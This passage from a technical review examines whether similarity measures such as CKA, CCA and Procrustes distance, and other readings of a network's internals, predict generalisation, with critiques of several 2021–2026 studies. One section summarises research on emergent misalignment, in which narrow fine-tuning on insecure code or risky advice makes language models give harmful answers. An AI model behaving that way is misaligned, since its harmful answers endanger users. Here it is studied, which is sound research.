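$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. An equivalent way to compute it is to form the matrix $XX^\top$, which records how similar each pair of inputs is in the first network, form $YY^\top$ for the second, and take the cosine of the angle between the two matrices. CKA does not change if someone rotates a representation or multiplies all of it by a constant. It does change if someone stretches one direction more than another.

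The link with CCA is easiest to see in a form that Del and Fishel (2022), in *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited*, take from Kornblith and colleagues. Let $u_i$ and $v_j$ be the principal components of the two representations over the inputs, scaled to length 1, and let $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ be proportional to their variances. The mean squared canonical correlation between two layers of width $p$ is

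$$\frac1p\sum_{i,j}\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2,$$

and linear CKA is

$$\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

Both add up the same squared overlaps, but CKA multiplies each by the variances of the two components.

The orthogonal Procrustes distance is an older measure. It rotates or reflects one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and reports the squared error that remains:

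$$\min_{R^\top R = I}\lVert Y - XR\rVert_F^2 = \lVert X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y\rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*.$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values. If both representations are first scaled to size 1, the distance runs from 0 to 2. As with CKA, rotations do not change it, but stretching can.

An artificial example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose two representations each have one direction with a standard deviation of 10 and twenty directions with a standard deviation of 1, all uncorrelated. The large direction is identical in both representations, but the small directions in one are unrelated to those in the other. Each unit records one direction, and each direction is its own canonical direction.

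| Measure | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | 0.05 |
| SVCCA, keeping 99% of the variance | 0.05 |
| SVCCA, keeping 80% of the variance | 1.00 |
| PWCCA | 0.33 |
| Procrustes (1 minus half the distance) | 0.83 |
| Linear CKA | 0.998 |

All these values are correct. They differ because the measures give different weight to the small directions, which hold a sixth of the variance. Which measure tracks generalisation best therefore depends on whether those directions affect performance, which only a comparison of the values with measured performance can show.

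### Tests against measured performance

Ding and colleagues made this comparison, starting from two requirements for a measure. It should respond to changes that affect what a network can do, and ignore changes that do not. They called these sensitivity and specificity.

The specificity test used pairs of BERT language models that differed only in their pre-training seed. Such models behave much alike, so layer 7 of one should be close to layer 7 of the other. PWCCA put these two layers further apart than layer 7 was from any other layer of its own network. CKA did better, putting layer 7 closer to its counterpart than to layers 4 or 10 of its own network. Under Procrustes distance, layers of the same network had to be four or five apart before they were further from each other than the two layer 7s were.

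To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first, and trained a linear classifier on the rest to tell positive from negative sentences, a task where guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy. They counted a deletion as detectable once a measure registered a larger change in the representation than a change of seed would produce. With PWCCA, this happened after about 55 per cent of the components were deleted, when accuracy had dropped from 80 to 75 per cent. With Procrustes distance, it took about 85 per cent, and accuracy had dropped to 70 per cent. With CKA, it took 97 per cent, and accuracy had dropped to 63 per cent.

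These results fit the artificial example. Small directions differ a lot from seed to seed, and PWCCA gives them enough weight to make similar networks look different. CKA gives them so little weight that its score hardly changes when they are removed, although some of them hold information that a classifier can use.

Ding and colleagues then used measured performance, rather than intuition, to judge which changes matter. From a collection of representations, they chose the one with the highest accuracy as the reference. For each of the others, they computed the distance to the reference and the absolute difference in accuracy, then calculated the rank correlation between the two. The table gives this correlation, Spearman's $\rho$, for the language models, averaged over layers where the test treats each layer separately. A "probe" is a linear classifier trained on the activations of one layer.

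| What varies between representations | Performance | PWCCA | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training seed and layer | Probe, question answering | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Pre-training seed and layer | Probe, sentiment | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Pre-training seed and deleted components | Probe, sentiment | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Fine-tuning seed | OOD accuracy, HANS | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
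| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | OOD accuracy, antonyms | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | OOD accuracy, numbers | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

The first three rows cover probes tested on familiar data and large differences between representations, such as the gap between an early layer and a late one. All the measures do fairly well on these rows.

The HANS row is the most relevant to generalisation. It covers 100 copies of one pre-trained BERT, each fine-tuned on MNLI with a different seed. The copies had similar accuracy on MNLI, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent on a part of HANS where the two sentences in each pair share words but the first does not imply the second. Ding and colleagues computed the distances using only MNLI inputs, and those distances still correlated with the differences on HANS. The correlation was strongest for PWCCA,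 followed by Procrustes distance and CKA, and the differences between measures were statistically significant at most layers. So some of the variation between seeds that looked like a fault of PWCCA in the specificity test is correlated with real differences in behaviour.

A correlation of 0.57 means that the ranking by distance accounts for about a third of the variation in the ranking by accuracy. The test also requires labelled HANS data, because its reference is the model with the highest accuracy on HANS. The result therefore supports the claim that models whose representations are close to those of a known good generaliser tend to generalise more like it. A researcher with 100 new models and no OOD scores would not know which one to use as the reference.

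The relation nearly disappears in the last two rows. These cover 100 smaller BERT models, one for each combination of ten pre-training seeds and ten fine-tuning seeds, tested on examples whose answers depend on antonyms or numbers. On the number examples, Ding and colleagues could not distinguish the correlations for most layers from zero. Correlations were also close to zero for 100 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with different seeds and tested on 19 kinds of corrupted images, averaging 0.06 for Procrustes distance and 0.04 for CKA.

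Ding and colleagues give two possible reasons. OOD accuracy varied less in these collections than on HANS, so there was less variation to predict. Pre-training seeds may also change representations in many ways that don't affect test performance, which would obscure the changes that do. If the second reason is correct, similarity scores should predict performance best among fine-tunes of one base model and worst among separately pre-trained models.

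### Comparing whole networks

Khandaita and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, returned to the antonym and number tests with a measure that uses all the layers at once. For each layer they start from the matrix $S$ of similarities between inputs and turn it into a table of probabilities:

$$P = \tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top + c\,HSH.$$

$H$ is the matrix that centres the rows and columns, $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, and $c$ is a positive number small enough that no entry of $P$ is negative. Each row of $P$ sums to 1, so $P$ describes a random walk between inputs that is more likely to move to inputs with similar representations in that layer. Multiplying the matrices of all eight layers gives a walk that takes one step in each layer. A pair of inputs gets a high value in the product if a chain of similar inputs connects them across the layers, and similarities that appear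 in only one layer tend to fade. The measure, AD-CKA, is the CKA between the products for two networks.

AD-CKA reached a rank correlation of 0.41 on the antonym test and 0.20 on the number test, compared with at most 0.24 and 0.12 for PWCCA, CKA and Procrustes distance. These values assume that the paper's table swaps the column headings for Kendall's $\tau$ and Spearman's $\rho$, since its figures for the three older measures match those of Ding and colleagues (2021) only if the headings are reversed. The match also suggests that the older measures' figures were taken from the 2021 paper and not from a new run.

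The antonym result is a clear improvement, but random walks may not be the reason. The older figures are averages over eight layers, including any that carry little information about the test, while AD-CKA produces one comparison per pair of networks. A simpler way to combine the layers might also have done better than the average. The result for numbers is less certain, because a rank correlation would have a standard error of about 0.10 even with 99 independent comparisons, and these are not independent, since groups of ten models share a pre-training seed.

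Other results in the same paper vary widely, and no measure was best throughout. Khandaita and Gerken also used a benchmark for predicting differences in accuracy on familiar data between models that differ only in training seed. For BERT on sentiment classification, AD-CKA reached 0.43, while CKA gave $-0.06$ and PWCCA $-0.33$. For ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, on the same task, AD-CKA reached only 0.14, while CKA and SVCCA both reached 0.66. For BERT on MNLI, AD-CKA gave $-0.09$, CKA 0.18 and SVCCA 0.32. Each figure comes from ten models, or 45 overlapping pairs, so some of the variation is probably chance. Khandaita and Gerken also chose different layers for different architectures and targets, an option not available for the single-layer measures.

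### Drift away from the original model

The original model is a natural reference for a fine-tuned one, and researchers have it before they see any OOD scores. Haralovic, Akkaraju and colleagues (2026), in *When Adaptation Hurts*, used this reference for MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical images. MedSAM's encoder processes the image, and a much smaller decoder draws the outline inside a box supplied by the user. They fine-tuned MedSAM on photographs of skin lesions in six ways and tested it on other skin photographs (close to the training data), and on breast ultrasound and mammograms (far from it). For each fine-tuned model, they computed the CKA between its layers and the original's on the same images. They then correlated these CKA values with the gain or loss in Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines from 0 to 1.

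On the ultrasound images and mammograms, the rank correlation was between 0.71 and 0.76 for four sets of measurements from the decoder side, and 0.09 for the encoder. Models whose decoders differed more from the original did worse on these images. On skin photographs, the correlations were close to zero for the decoder layers and about $-0.28$ for the encoder, so models whose encoders had changed more did slightly better.

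Haralovic and colleagues caution that their 3,000 observations are not independent. The observations combine methods, seeds and levels of error in the user's box, and many share images and an original model. They therefore treat their significance levels as descriptive. With only six methods, a large part of the correlation could come from a few that both disturbed the decoder and performed badly. LoRA applied to the whole model lost an average of 0.176 in Dice score on the distant images, and two forms of prompt tuning lost 0.154 and 0.172. The other three methods lost between 0.018 and 0.052.

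Using the original MedSAM as the reference also explains part of the result. It was hard to beat on ultrasound and mammograms, and a fine-tuned model with identical internals would match its performance exactly. If nearly every change to the internals makes performance worse, larger changes will go with larger losses. Where fine-tuning helps, just as much drift can be harmless. LoRA models trained with accurate boxes had an overall CKA of 0.77 with the original on mammograms, and their Dice score, averaged over levels of box error, fell from 0.60 to 0.38. On skin photographs, their CKA was lower, at 0.58, but their average Dice score stayed at 0.90.

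Haralovic and colleagues also tried LoRA on the encoder alone, which reduced the loss on distant images from 0.176 to 0.043. That fits the idea that decoder drift causes the loss. However, full fine-tuning also trains the decoder, and it lost the least, at 0.018. Its learning rate was ten times lower than that of the parameter-efficient methods, which may have limited the drift. A causal test would need to vary the decoder's drift while holding the rest of the training fixed. The study also measured CKA on the ultrasound images and mammograms, so using it as a warning would require unlabelled images from the new source.

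### Transfer between languages

Multilingual models offer another test. In zero-shot transfer, a researcher fine-tunes a model on a task in English and applies it to French without any French training examples. To explain why this works, several groups have passed sentences and their translations through one model and measured the similarity between the two sets of activations. Row $i$ of $X$ then holds the activations for an English sentence, and row $i$ of $Y$ holds those for its translation.

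Del and Fishel trained three multilingual models that differed only in how their layers normalise activations. After fine-tuning on English sentence pairs, all three reached 72 per cent accuracy in French and between 70 and 72 per cent in Bulgarian. For two of the models, CKA between languages was fairly high in every layer. For the third, it was close to zero from layer 6 to layer 12, and a second training run gave the same result. Those layers still matched more than half of 10,000 English sentences with their French translations, and their SVCCA and PWCCA values were about 0.5 to 0.8.

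Del and Fishel suspect that CKA's weighting by variance, its normalisation, or both cause the gap. The artificial example above shows how such a gap can arise. If the two representations instead share the twenty low-variance directions and differ in the high-variance one, CKA falls from 0.998 to 0.002 and the mean canonical correlation rises from 0.05 to 0.95. CKA can therefore be very low even when the representations agree in all but a few directions, if those few have very high variance.

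CCA has not been reliable in this setting either. One study used PWCCA and concluded that multilingual BERT's representations of different languages move apart from the early layers onwards, while studies that used CKA or looked at the model's behaviour found that they first come together. Del and Fishel report that replacing PWCCA with SVCCA or CKA was enough to make the first study's result agree with the others. They also report that the method of combining word activations into one vector per sentence affects the result.

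Del and Fishel's more basic objection is that these measures ignore whether a French sentence produces roughly the same values in the same units as its English translation. Transfer depends on this because the classifier learned from English applies fixed weights to fixed units. If every French activation were the exact negative of the English one, PWCCA, SVCCA and CKA would all equal 1 and Procrustes distance would be 0, because flipping every sign is a change of coordinates, which these measures ignore. But a two-class linear classifier with a threshold at zero would misclassify every French sentence whose English translation it classified correctly. Units already correspond within a single network, so a measure does not need to ignore changes of coordinates there. Del and Fishel therefore propose correlating each unit with itself across languages and averaging the results.

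### Do shared directions hold what tasks need?

If networks that generalise tend to find similar solutions, the directions that two networks share might be the most useful ones. Lewis, Gregor and Santos-Villalobos (2026) tested a similar idea in *Representation Selection via Cross-Model Agreement using Canonical Correlation Analysis*. They took pairs of image encoders of different sizes, ran CCA on their representations of the same images, and replaced each representation with its canonical variates, which have as many columns as the smaller encoder's representation. They then trained a linear classifier on these variates and measured its accuracy on new images from the same collection.

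Keeping only the directions that two encoders shared best often raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The encoder ViT-B reached 68.6 per cent with its original 768-dimensional representation and 73.1 per cent with the 384 directions it shared best with a smaller encoder, ViT-S. Reducing the representation to 384 principal components instead gave 68.4 per cent. Lewis and colleagues conclude that agreement between models is a better guide to useful directions than variance within one model.

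But CCA also whitens the representation, which can make a linear classifier easier to train even when no directions are discarded. When an encoder's partner is at least as large as it is, the projection keeps all of the encoder's directions and only whitens and rotates them, adding no information from the partner. Accuracy still rose, and the choice of partner hardly mattered. The smallest encoder, ViT-T, went from 34.2 per cent to 44.7, 44.8 and 44.8 per cent with three different partners. The fair baseline for a set of shared directions is therefore the full whitened representation.

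| Encoder (dimensions) | Original | Whitened, all directions | Shared with ViT-B (768) | Shared with ViT-S (384) | Shared with ViT-T (192) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (384) | 63.3 | 68.4 | – | – | 65.9 |
| ViT-B (768) | 68.6 | 74.7 | – | 73.1 | 69.9 |
| ViT-L (1,024) | 79.6 | 81.2 | 80.9 | 79.3 | 76.3 |

Compared with that baseline, keeping only the shared directions always lowers accuracy. The drop is small when the partner network is not much smaller, but it reaches nearly 5 points when ViT-B or ViT-L keeps only the 192 directions it shares best with ViT-T. The shared directions thus hold most of the information the classifier needs, but the other directions hold some too.

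There is no clear sign that selecting directions by agreement works better than selecting them by variance. If the principal components kept their original variances, as is usual, their fair baseline is the original representation. Reducing ViT-B to 384 principal components lowered accuracy by 0.2 points from that baseline, while reducing the whitened version to 384 shared directions lowered its accuracy by 1.6 points. Principal components also lost less accuracy in the other five comparisons. On Caltech-101, whose class sizes are very uneven, the CCA projection reduced accuracy even relative to the original representation, while principal components improved it.

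Using the same idea to choose features for a model-level analysis would be risky. Such an analysis has to explain why some models generalise better than others, and directions found in only some models may be part of the reason.

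## Can internals measured on familiar data predict performance on unfamiliar data?

A similarity score requires a second network as a reference. Researchers often have only one network and some data like its training data, so to predict how the network will perform on other data or tasks, they need a measurement of that network alone.

### Canonical correlations with class labels

CCA between a layer's activations and class labels provides such a measurement. A weighted sum of the label columns assigns a single number to each class, so the best match it can offer to $Xa$ is the average of $Xa$ within each class. The squared canonical correlation is therefore the share of the variance of $Xa$ that lies between classes:

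$$\rho^2=\frac{a^\top S_B\,a}{a^\top S_B\,a+a^\top S_W\,a}.$$

$S_B$ is the covariance of the class means, with each mean weighted by the size of its class, and $S_W$ is the average covariance of the activations around their own class mean. Linear discriminant analysis maximises $\lambda = a^\top S_B a / a^\top S_W a$. It finds the same directions as CCA because the squared canonical correlation, $\rho^2=\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, increases with $\lambda$. With $K$ classes there are at most $K-1$ non-zero correlations, because the label columns sum to 1 and the last one adds no information. A two-class task therefore gives one correlation per layer.

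*Hidden State Variability of Pretrained Language Models Can Guide Computation Reduction* tested CCA as one way to find the layers that suit a task. For each of six GLUE tasks, it compared the CCA score of each of RoBERTa's 24 layers with the performance of a classifier that read only that layer. Across layers, the correlation between the two was between 0.93 and 0.99. The paper's own measure is

$$\nu=\tfrac1K\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right),$$

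where $\Sigma_W$ and $\Sigma_B$ are versions of $S_W$ and $S_B$ that weight all classes equally, and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse. A low value means compact, well-separated classes. Its correlations with the classifiers' performance were slightly weaker, between $-0.87$ and $-0.98$.

CCA may have done better because it can use correlations between units to cancel noise. In a small example, two equally large classes have means that differ by 2 on unit 1 and are equal on unit 2, and both units have a variance of 1 within each class. If the units vary independently within classes, the canonical correlation is 0.71. If their correlation within classes is 0.9, CCA can subtract most of unit 2 from unit 1, which cancels most of the noise and raises the canonical correlation to 0.92. With Gaussian noise, the accuracy of the best linear classifier rises from 84 to 99 per cent. But $\nu$ is 0.5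 in both cases, because with two classes it depends only on the variation along the line between the class means.

The high correlations are not surprising, since the CCA score and the classifier both measure how well the same activations separate the same classes. The score can replace training 24 classifiers, but it does not show what happens when the inputs come from another source.

The paper used $\nu$ rather than CCA to choose which layers to fine-tune, because CCA needs a regularisation penalty and cross-validation to set it. The layer with the lowest $\nu$ was between layer 13 and layer 18, depending on the task. Tuning up to three layers ending at that one almost always beat tuning the same number of layers at the top of the network. On QQP, tuning only the bottom 14 layers matched full fine-tuning and saved more than 40 per cent of the computation. The middle layer was nearly as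 good a choice on the two tasks where the paper tested it, so some of the benefit comes from avoiding the top layers.

Each of these analyses deals with one task at a time. If the same inputs had labels for several tasks, a researcher could put all the label columns in $Y$ and use the canonical pairs to find directions in a layer that are relevant to several tasks.

### Two rules that fit the same data

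A label-based score cannot distinguish two networks that separate the familiar classes equally well using different rules. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) deliberately created this situation in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* by training 270 small Transformers (the type of network behind current language models) to label strings of brackets as true or false. Under the equal-count rule, a string is true if it has as many closing as opening brackets. Under the nested rule, the closing brackets must also never outnumber the opening ones, counting from the left. Half the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither, so either rule labelled every training string correctly.

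The 1,000 OOD strings, such as ))((, satisfied the equal-count rule but not the nested rule. Li and colleagues counted "false" as the correct answer, so a network that follows the nested rule scores 100 per cent and one that follows the equal-count rule scores 0. The networks had one to three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. Li and colleagues trained each combination of these settings with 15 combinations of seeds, which gave 270 networks. All of them scored at least 99 per cent on familiar strings. On the OOD strings, 66 scored 0 and 28 scored at least 90 per cent.

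To predict the rule, Li and colleagues looked at attention from the end of each familiar string, where the network gives its answer. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets up to position $j$. The position is a violation if $o(j)<c(j)$. A head tracks violations on a string if its attention $a(j)$ separates the two kinds of position, which means that for some threshold $t$ one of these statements holds throughout the string:

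$$a(j)\ge t \iff o(j)<c(j)\qquad\text{or}\qquad a(j)\ge t \iff o(j)\ge c(j).$$

They called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80 per cent of the familiar strings containing both kinds of position. Of these, violation-detecting heads always attended to violations, while sign-matching heads attended to violations if the last position was one and to the remaining positions otherwise. Of the networks with hierarchical heads, 81 per cent had only the sign-matching type, 9 per cent only the violation-detecting type and 8 per cent both.

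No one-layer network had a hierarchical head, and none learned the nested rule. For the 180 networks with two or three layers, Li and colleagues predicted the nested rule whenever a network had at least one such head, and counted a network as nested if its OOD accuracy was above 50 per cent. Of the networks with a hierarchical head, 96 per cent were nested (precision 0.96), but 32 per cent of nested networks had no such head (recall 0.68). This is possible because a Transformer can check nesting with almost uniform attention, according to an earlier theoretical result that Li and colleagues cite.

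They repeated the test on 79 six-layer language models that turn English statements into questions and differ essentially only in their random seeds. In the training sentences, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gave the same question as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The rules differ on sentences such as "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where only the second rule moves "does". The predictor was whether a model had an attention head in its first three layers that placed more than 0.2 of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80 per cent of familiar sentences. Its precision was 0.76 and its recall 0.85.

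These two figures make the head seem more predictive than it is. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head. A precision of 0.76 means that about 45 of those 59 followed the main-clause rule, and a recall of 0.85 then implies that about 53 models followed it in total. Predicting the rule for every model would therefore have been right 67 per cent of the time, compared with about 72 per cent for predictions based on the head. Models with the head still had significantly higher OOD accuracy, and the difference remained positive for a wide range of thresholds.

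### Prediction for networks left out of the fit

Li and colleagues calculated precision and recall on the whole population, so they also tested predictions on held-out networks. They compared the head rule with a random forest (an average of many decision trees) fitted to 15 simple attention statistics, such as the largest weight and the attention on the last tenth of the string. A third predictor used only the hyperparameters depth, width and weight decay. The table gives the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nested network above a randomly chosen non-nested one, where 0.5 is chance. For the question models, it gives the probability that a predictor ranks a network that follows the main-clause rule above one that follows the first-auxiliary rule.

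| Predictor | Brackets, random split | Brackets, unseen setting | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Hyperparameters | 0.95 | 0.54 | – |

A random split used 150 networks for fitting and 120 for testing, and hyperparameters predicted performance on unfamiliar data better than either measure of internals. A researcher who knows the performance of similar networks therefore gains little by measuring a new network's internals. Part of the prediction task is also easy, because a third of the networks have one layer and never learn the nested rule.

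The second column is more informative. All 30 test networks share a depth and a weight decay that do not occur together in the fitting data. Hyperparameters can hardly predict better than chance here, since only width varies among them and width had no significant effect on OOD accuracy. A value of 0.73 or 0.75 therefore means that internals distinguish networks that differ mainly in their seeds. The attention statistics do not involve violations and did about as well as the head rule on the bracket strings, so prediction does not require identifying the right mechanism.

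Li and colleagues predict a single outcome, which can hide which rule a network follows. Eighteen one-layer bracket networks, for example, followed neither rule on the OOD strings and instead answered "true" if the first bracket was an opening one and "false" otherwise. About 55 per cent of the OOD strings begin with a closing bracket, so these networks scored about 55 per cent. Judged by accuracy alone, they appear to be halfway between the other two rules.

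The three rules can be told apart by scoring strings that begin with an opening bracket separately from strings that begin with a closing one. The equal-count rule scores 0 on both, the nested rule scores 100 on both, and the first-bracket rule scores 0 on the first kind and 100 on the second. The sum of the two scores separates nested from equal-count networks, and the difference between them identifies the first-bracket networks. CCA could relate the sum and the difference to separate patterns of internals. But in this population, the pattern related to the difference might reflect little more than hyperparameters, because all 18 first-bracket networks had one layer and no weight decay.

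### Heads that predict a rule but work against it

A head can predict that a network follows the nested rule without helping to apply it. To test whether the bracket networks used their hierarchical heads, Li and colleagues replaced every head's attention with equal attention to all earlier positions, which removes any tracking of violations. OOD accuracy fell in networks with violation-detecting heads, as expected if those heads help apply the nested rule, but rose in networks with sign-matching heads. Both types of head predicted about equally well that a network followed the nested rule, yet the sign-matching heads suppressed it. Changing one head at a time gave the same pattern with smaller effects, and so did replacing each head's attention with its average over the OOD strings.

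The contrast depends on how the heads are classified. Li and colleagues classified them here by their behaviour on the OOD strings. When they used behaviour on familiar strings, as the prediction does, removing attention tended to lower OOD accuracy for both types. This may be partly because a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings attended to violations on OOD strings instead. The clearest evidence of suppression therefore concerns heads that are still sign-matching on OOD strings, and a researcher with only familiar data could not identify those heads in advance.

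Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads are either a by-product of learning the nested rule or a mechanism that malfunctions on out-of-distribution strings. They reject the idea that the heads are left over from early training, because weight decay tends to remove such leftovers but made these heads more common.

Tests on familiar data would have missed most of this. Removing attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, and its effects on familiar and OOD accuracy had a correlation of only 0.24 across networks. In the question models, removing the predictive heads changed OOD accuracy by at most one percentage point and did not affect familiar accuracy. A model-level CCA could therefore give a large positive weight to a feature like the sign-matching head, even though removing it would improve the score.

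### The geometry of familiar classes

Li and colleagues knew which rules to look for, but researchers usually have no list of rules for photographs. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for general properties of the activations that precede failure. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, varying the architecture, depth, optimiser, learning rate, weight decay and seed. Every classifier scored above 99 per cent on the training images and between 88 and 95 per cent on new CIFAR-10 images. To measure OOD performance, the researchers froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its last hidden layer to recognise CIFAR-100 or ImageNet classes that the network had not trained on.

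They computed every candidate measure, or marker, from CIFAR-10 images alone. The most distinctive ones describe the cloud of activations that the images of one class form. Imagine projecting the clouds of two classes onto a random subspace. $N_{\text{crit}}$ is the smallest number of dimensions at which a flat boundary can still separate them at least half the time, so a low value means that the classes are easy to tell apart. For $P$ classes, the theory that Chou and colleagues use gives

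$$N_{\text{crit}}=\frac{P\,D}{\Psi\,(1+R^{-2})}.$$

The effective dimension $D$ is roughly the number of directions in which a cloud extends, and the effective radius $R$ is the cloud's spread relative to its distance from the centre. Both give extra weight to points that matter for drawing the boundary. The utility $\Psi$ lies between 0 and 1. It is low when the network compresses its classes inefficiently and approaches 0 as the clouds shrink to points.

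Networks with higher $D$ and higher $\Psi$ did better on new classes across different architectures, sizes, optimisers and OOD datasets. The participation ratio, a simpler estimate of dimension, was also a strong predictor. CIFAR-10 accuracy and the sparsity of activations correlated weakly and inconsistently with the OOD score. Numerical rank predicted the score well in most settings but failed in a few. Chou and colleagues interpret low $D$ and $\Psi$ as overspecialisation, where a network keeps only the few features needed for its familiar classes.

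The result for $D$ conflicts with a simple reading of label CCA. In the formula, a smaller $D$ makes the familiar classes easier to separate, but it was associated with worse performance on new ones. If each class shrank to a single point, all the non-zero canonical correlations with the labels would be 1, and $\Psi$ would be close to 0. A layer can therefore have a perfect CCA score on its training classes and still transfer badly. This does not contradict the RoBERTa results, because those labels came from the task of interest and not from the network's training data.

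Higher dimension goes with better generalisation only among trained networks with similar accuracy on familiar data. Untrained networks have very high dimension but generalise poorly. The relation also depends on the kind of shift in the data. When Chou and colleagues tested the classifiers on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 images with the same ten classes, ordinary CIFAR-10 accuracy was the best predictor.

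### A test on published image models

Chou and colleagues then used $D$ and $\Psi$ to choose between pretrained models. The PyTorch library offers two versions of the weights for 20 ImageNet architectures. The second version is always more accurate on ImageNet, but it may not transfer better to other datasets. They measured the transfer accuracy of both versions on nine other datasets and predicted that the version with higher $D$ and $\Psi$ would do better. In the 126 comparisons where one version was higher on both, the prediction was right 92 times, or 73 per cent. They report 37 per cent for a rule that picks the version with higher ImageNet accuracy.

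The two percentages appear to cover different sets of models. The 126 comparisons correspond to 14 architectures with nine datasets each, although the paper's text mentions 15. The 37 per cent matches 67 correct out of 180, which would be all 20 architectures. The accuracies the paper lists for the 14 show that the ImageNet rule was right in 40 of the 126 comparisons, or 32 per cent, so the markers' lead is slightly larger when both methods are compared on the same models.

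The markers have a much smaller advantage over a baseline that always chooses the first version, which requires no measurements and would have been right in 85 comparisons, or 67 per cent. The markers predicted better transfer from the first version for 13 of the 14 architectures, so their entire advantage over this baseline comes from WideResNet, where they predicted better transfer from the second version and were right on eight of nine datasets. The test therefore supports the claim that higher ImageNet accuracy can go with worse transfer, but it gives little evidence that the markers can be used to identify which architectures are exceptions.

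This is the only study here with a genuine vector of scores for each network, but it analyses the nine datasets separately, and the results differ between them. For the 13 architectures where the markers favoured the first version, that version did better on flower photographs in 12 cases and tied in one, but the second version did better on pet photographs in ten. Many ImageNet classes are dog breeds, so specialising in ImageNet may help with pets and hurt with flowers.

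CCA could test this by looking for one combination of markers that correlates with good transfer overall and another that correlates with doing well on pets relative to flowers. To prevent architecture from dominating the fit, each row could hold the differences between the two versions of one architecture. That would leave 20 rows for nine scores and several markers, which is very few for plain CCA.

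### Which questions bring out harmful answers

For a language model, the unfamiliar data may be questions unrelated to its fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning a safety-trained model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can lead it to give harmful answers to such questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It affects some questions much more than others, and *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) examines whether activations from before the fine-tuning predict which questions are most affected.

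They worked with two versions of Qwen2.5, each with 32 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them on insecure code or risky financial advice. Other language models then rated the answers to 320 questions about harmful topics or 1,414 general questions on a scale from 0 to 100. For each question $i$, Zhang and colleagues took the activation vector $a_i$ that the question alone produced before the narrow fine-tuning, drew 150 random directions $d_j$, and computed the squared projections

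$$z_{ij}=(a_i^\top d_j)^2.$$

They fitted the ratings to these 150 features with the Lasso, a linear regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to zero. Under cross-validation, the features explained between 20 and 50 per cent of the variance in ratings, and permutation tests showed that this was very unlikely to happen by chance. Zhang and colleagues' presentation of the work adds that the typical error was 3 to 7.5 points lower than when predicting the average rating for every question. If the error fell least where the features explained the least variance, and most where they explained the most, the ratings had a standard deviation of about 25 points and the typical error was still between 17 and 23 points.

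Each row here is a question, so the result concerns which questions are risky for a given model, not which of several models is safer. A question's activations also reflect its topic and wording. The Lasso may have learned that requests about certain subjects tend to get harmful answers, which a model given only the text might predict equally well. Comparing the predictions with the average rating does not rule this out. A somewhat harder baseline is the original pre-trained model's rating on each question. Its correlation with the rating after fine-tuning averaged about 0.30 on the two larger question sets, or 9 per cent of the variance, so the activations seem to add something beyond this baseline.

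The study predicts one rating at a time, from one layer at a time. Zhang and colleagues note that the original model cannot fully determine the ratings, because fine-tuning it on different data puts different questions at risk. CCA could separate the influence of the original model from that of the fine-tuning data if $Y$ had one column of ratings for each fine-tuning dataset. A first pair that weighted all the columns similarly would describe questions that are risky whatever the dataset. A later pair that contrasted insecure code with medical advice would describe questions that only one of those two datasets puts at risk.

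*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) took a direction associated with misalignment from the activations of a model trained on insecure code and removed it from those of the same base model trained on bad medical advice. This made harmful answers more frequent, whereas removing the medical model's own direction made them less frequent. A predictor fitted after one kind of fine-tuning may therefore fail after another.

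### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition now testing whether internals can predict robustness in models that solve olympiad-level mathematics. A participant's system receives a problem, a model that solves it correctly, and a type of change to the problem, such as new values for the lengths in a geometry question. The system must predict whether the model will still be right on the changed versions. The correct label is "not robust" if the model fails on most of them. The organisers write each solution as a short program, which lets them generate new versions of a problem with known answers.

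Systems may use weights, activations, token probabilities and other statistics of a model's behaviour. The organisers plan 150 training problems and 30 secret test problems, with at least eight models, which gives about 1,200 model-problem pairs for training and 240 for testing.

They have tested two baselines on a sample of the data, using one model with 8 billion parameters. A probe trained on the activations at the last token of the problem reached 58 per cent accuracy, and a classifier based on the model's confidence as it writes its solution reached 69 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. These are the best results among several types of classifier, with reported margins of 7.5 and 10 points, so the probe may be no better than chance. The confidence classifier, which did better, does not read the problem's representation directly.

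No results appear to be public as of early October 2026. Submissions close on 25 October, according to the competition's website (the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*), and Štefánik and colleagues schedule the final leaderboard for 1 December.

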